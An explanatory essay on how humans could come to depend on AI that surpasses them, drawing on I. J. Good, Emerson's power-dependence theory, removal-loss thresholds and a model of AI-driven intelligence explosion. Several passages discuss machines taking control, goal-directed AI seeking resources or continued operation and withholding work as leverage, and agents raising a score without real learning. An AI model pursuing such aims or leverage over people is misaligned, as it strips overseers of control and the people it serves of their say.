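# Human dependence on machines that surpass human ability: how it could come about

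## Where the idea comes from and where AI stands now

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought. In one family of scenarios about AI, humans come to depend on machines that surpass their ability. These scenarios run in roughly the same order. People build the first capable machines, which soon exceed human ability, in most versions because the machines take over the job of improving machines. People then find that they cannot manage without them. In milder versions, people remain in charge of the machines but badly need them, as a city does its water supply. In harsher versions, the machines, or the few people who control them, in practice make the decisions that everyone else has to live with.

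The idea is older than the electronic computer, and for most of its history nobody could check any of it against a working system, but by the end of 2026 people can check some of it.

### Origins of the idea

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the whole sequence in 1962 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing to break German codes during the Second World War, and had helped to build and run some of the first electronic computers. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, explain how it was built, and have it design a successor that was bigger and "far more economical".

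Good expected science to develop far faster than ever before at this point. Medicine would advance greatly from one month to the next, and scientists "might have to take a back seat". But the machines would also cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient low-grade robots. Good thought the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to do so to "compensate for the problems created by their own existence".

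The dependence begins with that remedy. A society adopts the machines because they are useful, but their use creates problems that only the machines can solve. Giving them up would then leave the society worse off than if it had never had them. The essay describes no conquest. The robots take orders from people, although their "brains" are in the main machines. Good wanted there eventually to be a single machine of this kind, controlled by the United Nations.

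Good guessed that the date would be 1978. He was badly wrong, which counts against him as a forecaster, but the steps of his argument do not depend on the date. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful". These would retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. According to a more sceptical editorial note at the end of the essay, some problems might hold up even a very good machine for a very long time, and human scientists might keep an edge where the clues come from experiences that do not translate into machine language.

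Good (1959) had already stated the core of the idea three years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work. Whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

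Later writers most often quote Good's 1965 version, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Economists and AI researchers still dispute how fast such an explosion would be, if it happened at all.

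The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good's passage often drop the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. The condition changes the claim a good deal, because Good assumed that people would have to learn from the machine how to control it, and so would depend on it even for that. Whether docility would be enough to make this a good arrangement is a separate question.

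Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But in a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Others had seen parts of the sequence before him. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors, and that machines would come to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, treating them kindly on the whole. He saw that the machines of his day relied on people to reproduce and repair them, but held that if people could no longer destroy their machines, human servitude had already begun. Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had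 started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage (cited in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

After Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did the most to spread the idea, which he called the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought laws could not prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. He also repeated the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with such powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

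### What a model, training, compute and an agent are

In 1962 Good suspected that ordinary programming might not be enough, and that an intelligent machine might need networks resembling those of the brain. It would be trained like a baby, through demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement. This is roughly how companies build AI systems today.

A *model* turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, by computing with a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights fix how strongly the many simple units of an artificial neural network act on one another. Engineers set the weights by *training* the model rather than choosing each one by hand. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A language model,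 such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is first trained to predict what comes next in stretches of text. Later training rewards it for answers that people prefer or that pass a program's check, such as code that runs.

Because the weights come from this procedure rather than from a person's design, engineers can inspect every number in a model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. This is why Barrat calls neural networks "black box" systems.

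*Compute* is the processing power that chips provide for training and running AI. With more compute, a company can train larger models, train them for longer, and run more copies at once. An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps by itself. For example, an agent asked to repair a program opens the files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Claims about machines replacing people are mostly about agents, because an agent does the job itself, while a chatbot that only answers questions leaves the job to its user.

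### What AI can do in December 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, and there was a million-dollar prize for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found working with Claude.

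He published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the accepted statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then checked the proof itself.

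In September, OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

People contributed much more to some results than to others. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. According to press coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), OpenAI got most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each. Torres also notes that the checks establish that the Riemann proof is correct but do not explain it. Written versions run past 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas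 will take years. Until then, mathematicians who build on the theorem will rely on an argument they can verify by machine but cannot follow.

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and its announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists what the model did in tests before release. The model helped engineers complete software migrations (moving a large program from one technical base to another) that would otherwise have been infeasible. It designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours.

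Mathematics and programming suit machines unusually well, though, because a computer can immediately check whether an attempt has worked. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on a broader range of work, using 240 paid freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, video production, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of past jobs. The median project had taken the human professional 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. An agent received the client's brief and accompanying files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

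In October 2025 the best of six agents succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators marked nearly half of the agents' deliverables as poor in quality and over a third as incomplete, and about one in six had corrupted files. In one typical failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple code for charts. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times the earlier best.

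That is very fast progress on a hard test, but the score counts every project equally, long or short, so it doesn't show whether agents mainly finish the short ones. Mazeika and colleagues also left out physical work, jobs that involve talking with the client (such as tutoring), and jobs done in a team (such as project management). They warn that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at these kinds of work.

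### Surpassing people field by field

Within two weeks in November 2026, an AI company reported that its new model still fell short of a paid professional on more than half of a set of ordinary freelance jobs, and a mathematician working with AI settled a question that human mathematicians had failed to answer since 1859. Machines surpass people in one field after another, not at a single level of ability, and the order has little to do with how hard people find the work. The phrase "surpasses human ability" therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified field.

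Good's 1965 definition sets a much higher bar, requiring a machine to far surpass everyone at every intellectual activity. The current term for nearly the same thing is *superintelligence*, which means a machine that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. Claude Fable 5.2 is not a superintelligence. But much of what Good described could happen without one, because different steps of his sequence need different abilities. Machines have to be good at AI research to speed up their own improvement. To do without people altogether, they would need to be good at mining, building and repair, where skill at proofs helps little. And an official may come to rely on a machine that is better than the official at one kind of decision and useless at everything else.

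Whether the rest of the sequence follows turns on these questions:

1. What separates depending on a machine from merely using one?
2. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, does progress speed up enough to carry them rapidly past human ability?
3. How long would the machines go on needing people to build, supply and repair them?
4. Would human work keep its value once machines can do it?
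5. Would people keep the skills to manage without the machines if they had to?
6. Could machines come to settle decisions in practice while people stay formally in charge?
7. Would governments go on serving people whose work they no longer need?
8. If the machine means well and does its job, would depending on it be bad at all?

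## What it means to depend on a machine

People use machines all day without depending on most of them. Someone whose pocket calculator breaks can do the sum on a phone, but someone whose dialysis machine breaks needs another within days. The sociologist Richard Emerson's definition of dependence, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), explains the difference. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B provides and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. Ease includes what A would have to give up, so an alternative that would ruin A barely reduces the dependence.

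### Dependence and power

Emerson wanted the definition to explain power. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B will put up with a lot to keep something that only A provides, so A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which Emerson wrote as Pab = Dba. Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, so the same person can dominate one neighbour and give way to another. It also extends to matters unrelated to what A provides. Emerson observed that someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crime. By the same logic, a company whose software a government cannot do without might win concessions on tax or privacy.

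Most dependence runs both ways, so Emerson defined A's *power advantage* as the difference, Pab − Pba. He illustrated it with invented scores for a group of five. The least valued member depends on the group at a strength of 5, and the group depends on that member at a strength of 1, so the group has an advantage of 4. If the member loses interest and the 5 drops to 1, the advantage disappears. For the most valued member, the scores start out reversed, and the group restores balance by giving this member so much status that leaving would hurt, which raises the member's dependence to 5 as well. The difference is then zero in both cases, but Emerson stressed that balance does not cancel power, and the group and its most valued member can still influence each other strongly.

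People could therefore depend heavily on machines without being at a disadvantage, as long as the other side needed people just as much. They could also lose power without becoming more dependent, if the other side came to need them less.

### Four ways to restore the balance

Under Emerson's formula, an imbalance can shrink in exactly four ways. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side provides or find it elsewhere, and the stronger side can come to want more of what the weaker side provides or lose other sources of it.

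An example of the first of these comes from *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), in which Oh, Lee and colleagues asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days. One graduate student usually had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor. During the study she still had no substitute for it, but she wanted less from it because she had decided that her English didn't have to be perfect.

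Large companies try the second. Meta and Microsoft have been looking for ways to stop their employees using Anthropic's Claude, in what Hale describes as an attempt to reduce reliance on third-party AI (*Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*, 2026). Individual users may find this harder. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), which applies Emerson's theory to AI assistants, points out that an assistant may hold years of someone's preferences and commitments in a form that no other provider can take over. Switching then means losing that history, which makes even an equally good rival a worse alternative.

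The third way is to make the stronger party want something the weaker party has. Emerson had status and money in mind. A government that relies on an AI company could give it contracts and public honours the company would hate to lose.

The fourth is for the weaker parties to combine. Emerson's example was organised labour. Hospitals that each license the same diagnostic system could negotiate as a single buyer, which would give them more leverage because the vendor can do without one hospital but perhaps not all of them.

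Emerson separated these four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. The imbalance remains, and the next demand may be worse. Another participant in the South Korean study seems to have become more comfortable with dependence in a similar way, without becoming less dependent. The participant had once thought of using language models as cheating, but had come to think that people who abstain are only hurting themselves.

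### Measuring dependence by what removal would cost

Emerson gave no unit for dependence and thought each field would have to find its own. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes one for people and machines at work on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For an activity that uses both, she asks what share of the output would disappear if all the people left, and what share would disappear if the people stayed and all the machines left. Each share is a *removal loss*.

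Removing people from farming would reduce the harvest by 100%, because ploughs and combine harvesters do not run farms by themselves. Removing the machines and farming like medieval peasants would probably reduce it by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because most of the harvest needs both people and machines, so removing either one eliminates most of it.

Chess is at the other extreme. If the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar, removing people helps. A person paired with a computer can draw against another computer by deferring to their own computer on every move, but then the person contributes nothing.

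Cotra uses the two losses to define three thresholds:

- *Adequacy*: the loss from removing people first falls below 100%, which means that machines can just produce something by themselves, however badly.
- *Parity*: losing the machines first costs more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: removing the people first raises output.

A laboratory that would lose 60% of its output without its people and 80% without its machines has passed parity, but it still depends heavily on its people. Cotra's standard for "full automation" of AI research is a little beyond parity. It is met if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She also notes that machines could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since nobody would hand research over to machines that could only just do it.

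Farming has not reached even the first of these thresholds, yet few people could eat without its machines. People can therefore depend heavily on machines long before the machines can do anything alone. The thresholds instead measure how much an activity depends on people, which has so far stayed at 100% in every major sector.

The measure does not account for how much anyone wants the output, and people could manage without chess computers. It also depends on what counts as output. Members of a chess club come to enjoy playing each other, so removing the people would eliminate all of the club's output. Finally, the measure does not show how long the loss would last or who would decide to impose it.

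Removal losses are also hard to observe once people rely on the machines. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which 57 experienced software developers chose more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. METR's earlier study, in the first half of 2025, had found that AI made developers 19% slower. In the later one, returning developers appeared to be 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. But between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted to holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to join, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low, because the developers and tasks that would have lost most without AI were missing from the data.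 Both experiments predate the current models.

### Use, dependence, subordination and loss of control

A person can use a machine heavily without depending on it much, though the two are easily confused. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, counts thoughts and behaviour that point to habitual use of language models as signs of dependence. Most respondents reported them often or very often, and mainly linked them to getting through routine work faster. By Emerson's definition, an engineer who could do the same work by hand in slightly more time is a heavy user but only slightly dependent.

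*Subordination* means that another party in practice makes a person's decisions. People have *lost control* of a machine when they can no longer stop it, correct it or change what it does. This can happen with a machine that nobody needs, such as a computer virus that has spread too widely to remove.

*Disempowerment* is the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them and their society. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that neither dependence nor a temporary loss of control amounts to permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, study something narrower they call situational disempowerment. An AI assistant disempowers a user in this sense if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not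 really their own, or act against their values. They give the example of someone who could once navigate by the stars and now uses satellite navigation. This traveller has lost a skill and, by Emerson's definition, depends on the satellites, but is no less able to go where they want.

Four familiar relationships help to distinguish dependence, subordination and loss of control. A city depends on its electricity grid about as heavily as people depend on anything. But it is not subordinate to the grid, which makes none of its decisions, and it has not lost control of the grid, because engineers can shut down any part of it.

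A small child depends on its parents and is also subordinate to them, since they decide where it lives and when it goes to bed. Sharma and colleagues consider this deference appropriate. It fades as the child grows up and learns to manage without them. The parents also want the child's affection, which gives even a toddler some power over them.

A king who cannot follow the accounts signs whatever his minister of finance puts in front of him. He has all the formal authority but is subordinate to the minister in matters of money. He keeps control if he can replace the minister with someone as good, but if nobody else understands the treasury, dismissing the minister would ruin the king, and his right to do so is of little use. His control therefore depends on the availability of other capable ministers, who are the alternatives in Emerson's account.

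A patient under anaesthetic depends on the surgeon completely and cannot stop or correct anything. But the patient chose the surgeon, agreed to one particular operation, and will be able to complain after waking up in a few hours. Few people would call this disempowerment. In these four cases, the depth of the dependence matters less than whether the dependent party can get out of it.

### When the machine wants nothing

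Emerson's theory is hard to apply to machines. A household badly wants cold food, but its refrigerator has no wants, so the formula, taken literally, gives the refrigerator a large power advantage over the household.

That is absurd, and Emerson's own account explains why. Power appears only when the stronger party demands something that goes against the weaker party's wishes, and a refrigerator makes no demands. Emerson's equations describe actors, by which he meant people and groups. A machine without aims of its own therefore holds no power, however much people depend on it. Whoever can withhold the machine or set conditions on its use holds the power that this dependence creates.

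Dependence on AI usually involves at least three parties: the users, the machine and its owner. The users need the machine for their work, and the owner decides who can use it and on what terms. The owner needs revenue from the users as a whole but can easily do without any one of them. Emerson described the same pattern in a town with a single lender and many people who want to build houses.

Users can lose access to a machine for reasons unrelated to how they use it or what it does. In August 2026 SpaceX bought Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. OpenAI then proposed 12 November as the date its models would stop working in Cursor. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026), the reason was Cursor's new owner, not how programmers were using the tool.

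The owner of a machine may also have to answer to someone. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. Most of the users who lost access because of this dispute between a company and a state had no vote in that state. Finding out who gains power from people's dependence on AI therefore means following the chain of control up to someone who can make a demand and enforce it.

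The chain would end differently if the machine had aims, which it could have without being conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish goal-directed behaviour from conscious intention, and argue that a system pursuing some objective might seek resources or continued operation because these help it to succeed. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that capable AI need not seek power. But if a machine did steadily pursue an outcome, and could withhold its work to get it, it would be an actor in Emerson's sense. The owner, much like the users, would then need something from a party that could refuse.

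People can also subordinate themselves to a machine without being told to. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some users addressed it as "Master", asked its permission for basic decisions, or sent messages it had written to romantic partners word for word. Emerson measures power by the resistance it could overcome, but these users were not resisting. Such cases are rare. Even the most common severe pattern, serious potential to distort the user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study also mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could seldom see what users did next. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so dissatisfaction may not end the pattern. If people follow a machine's advice without resistance, whoever shapes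 that advice can steer them without making any open demand.

### One person and a whole society

Oh and colleagues analysed the diaries of ten people who managed without language models for four days, though not comfortably. They put off some tasks, abandoned others, and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. Several had underestimated how long their work would take. They went back to search engines and, reluctantly, to asking other people for help, which many saw as burdening them. Some found people more helpful than the language models. One student said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted she could.

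The study cannot show how common any of this is, because it had only ten participants and the researchers chose them for their heavy use. It does show that the participants could fall back on colleagues who still knew things and on websites that other people had written. If everyone lost the machines on the same day, those colleagues would be short of help too. A society can therefore depend on a machine far more than each of its members appears to, and adding up the results of such experiments would understate that dependence. A failure that hits everyone at once is quite possible. In November 2025 an outage at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services worldwide.

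Some participants felt unable to give up language models because everyone else was using them and anyone who stopped would fall behind. This is real dependence for the individual, but part of it comes from competition and would disappear if everyone stopped together. No individual can bring that about alone, and a group that agreed to stop would have to worry about outsiders who did not.

Sharma and colleagues make a related distinction between what happens to one user in a conversation and the structural disempowerment that Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions come to need people less. Someone may think clearly and act on their own values when talking to a chatbot, and still live in a society that cannot feed itself without machines.

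### Temporary and permanent dependence

Whether dependence is temporary or permanent is a question of how long it would take to restore an alternative and what would happen to people in the meantime. In the diary study, participants only had to wait four days, and some saved up their tasks for the fifth. But dependence that is reversible in principle can be inescapable in practice if the harm would come before the alternative was ready. In farming, for example, people know in principle how to grow food by hand, and many could learn, but a crop takes months to ripen and stored food could run out first.

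Equipment and written instructions may not be enough to restore an alternative either. In a conversation with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind all the machines and textbooks. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing, is in the workers' heads. Lee argues that AI systems might lack this knowledge too. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on it, and that very capable systems could use trial and error to work out what they had missed.

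If companies train AI on what their workers know, and the workers then retire without successors, the practical knowledge that isn't in textbooks will remain only in the machines. Restoring human production could then take decades, unless the machines were still available to teach people.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failing to recover from dependence by a given date is weak evidence that it is permanent, and that a claim of permanence needs some reason why recovery would stay out of reach. One such reason is that somebody prevents recovery. Cotra expects every country to rely entirely on an automated military after machines pass supremacy in producing AI. People who then wanted to rebuild an alternative would need the consent of whoever controlled those forces, or of the machines themselves if nobody controlled them.

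## Whether AI that does AI research would rapidly exceed human ability

Keeping an alternative to a machine takes time. If machines overtook people over a century, old skills, rival suppliers and hand-run equipment could continue alongside them. People would have to rely on whatever alternatives already existed if it took only two years.

Good's argument for a fast change required a machine that surpasses people at everything, but current versions require it to surpass them only at improving AI. Its successors would manage the rest. As *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* in Situational Awareness puts it, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research".

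### The four premises

The argument needs all of these to be true:

1. People can build AI systems that do AI research as well as the best human researchers.
2. These systems can run in great numbers and at high speed.
3. Returns to research are high enough for each round of improvement to speed up the next.
4. Nothing else that research needs, such as chips or time for experiments, caps the pace.

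The result would be an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to prepare for one. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, whose companies would automate the research.

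The first two premises would be enough for a large one-off jump in speed, because the research workforce would suddenly be much bigger. A human researcher takes many years to train, but a company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips can run, and improving the model would improve every copy at once. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. The paper estimates that one leading company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, according to 董's Chinese news report on it, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. This estimate assumes that such a system would cost about as much to run as the best current models.

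Whether the pace would then keep rising depends on the third and fourth premises, and experts disagree about these. In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities about these scenarios. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly expected agents to get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see the newest systems first but also have more reason to believe in them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop also disagreed about how far the automation could go.

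Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at AI research to themselves. If they are right, the public would be slow to find out how far the process had gone.

### When progress speeds itself up

Economists have a simple model of research that makes the third premise precise. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. Let E be research effort. The model is:

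growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is the percentage by which A rises each month, and c is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because ten times as many researchers make less than ten times the progress when they duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as the easier ideas run out.

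While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers there are. Once AI does it, E rises in step with A, because software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Replacing E with A makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research*, or r. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and each improvement speeds up the next, whereas if r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

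Suppose that β is 0.5 and that A takes six months to double for the first time. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before:

| λ | r | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | Next ten take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 45 months | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 11.2 months | 84 months | 167 months |

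Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. Even with r at 0.8, that takes only seven years, so a value below 1 does not guarantee slow progress. The rows differ more in the second ten doublings, which take less than two years in the top row and about fourteen in the bottom one. Someone who had seen only the first few doublings would have trouble telling which row applied.

With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 90 months. This is a mathematical singularity, which no real process can reach. There must be some best possible software for a given set of chips, though nobody knows how far away it is. The model also doesn't show how clever the machines would get. A thousandfold rise in A could mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality, or a smaller number of much better ones, and only the second would make AI far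 more capable than humans.

### Estimates of r

The model also gives a way to estimate r from history. If research effort grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows r times as fast. So if the number of researchers doubled every two years while software efficiency doubled every year, r would be 2.

The research organisation Forethought makes this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from several areas of machine learning and computer science, with the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. It finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1. According to 董, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates from about 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If returns like these held after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast as today in about a year and a half.

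The time to a tenfold speed-up varies widely across that range of r. With β at 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, it takes about 20 months if r is 1.9 but 81 months if r is 1.2. A tenfold rise in a year and a half therefore needs an r near the top of the range or a first doubling in less than six months, which is quite plausible if millions of AI researchers begin work at once.

A more basic problem with the estimates is that the number of chips available for experiments grew enormously over the same years as the number of researchers. If part of the progress came from the extra chips, a calculation that counts only researchers overstates their contribution. In that case, r would be lower than estimated in a world where software improves but the supply of chips stays the same. Past returns may also be a poor guide to future ones if the easiest ideas have already been found.

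*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy, not only software. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so a better AI system might help to design better chips, which help to train a better AI system. In a second feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, which can happen even when the software loop alone would be too weak to do so.

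A simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and only 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. This gives some support to the claim that full automation of software research would lead to an explosion. It gives no support to the argument's first premise, that full automation is coming, because the simulation assumes it.

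### What AI already does in AI research

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* reported that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code measures quantity, not quality. Staff also now use Claude for tools and clean-up work that nobody would have done before, so some of the extra code is worth less than the code people used to write by hand.

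In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they could have without any AI. This is weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects. In METR's 2025 experiment, AI slowed developers down by 19%, but they believed it was speeding them up.

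Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and real training runs have not become 52 times faster. But every model faced the same task, so their results can be compared fairly.

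A second test gave agents a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise machines smarter than they are. Researchers measured how much each attempt closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% by coming up with their own hypotheses, designing and running the experiments, and sharing their findings with each other.

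The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, at a cost of about $18,000 in compute. The extra hours don't count much against the result, because the second premise is about being able to put in 800 hours at short notice for about $22 an hour. It matters more that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The agents may have been very good at raising a particular score without learning much about supervision in general.

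By August, according to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models. Even if the estimate is exactly right, people were still leading about three quarters of the work, so the first premise was not yet true. But given how quickly the share rose, it may soon be much higher.

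### Whether AI progress has sped up

None of this shows that AI itself is improving faster. A company could automate much of its work without its models improving any faster, if the automated work had not been limiting its progress.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main measure combined scores from many tests of AI ability into one number, and the data covered unreleased models as well as public ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

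However, other reasonable ways of analysing the data put the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this drop may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so the result may not apply to messier work.

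METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this properly because, METR says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

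The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

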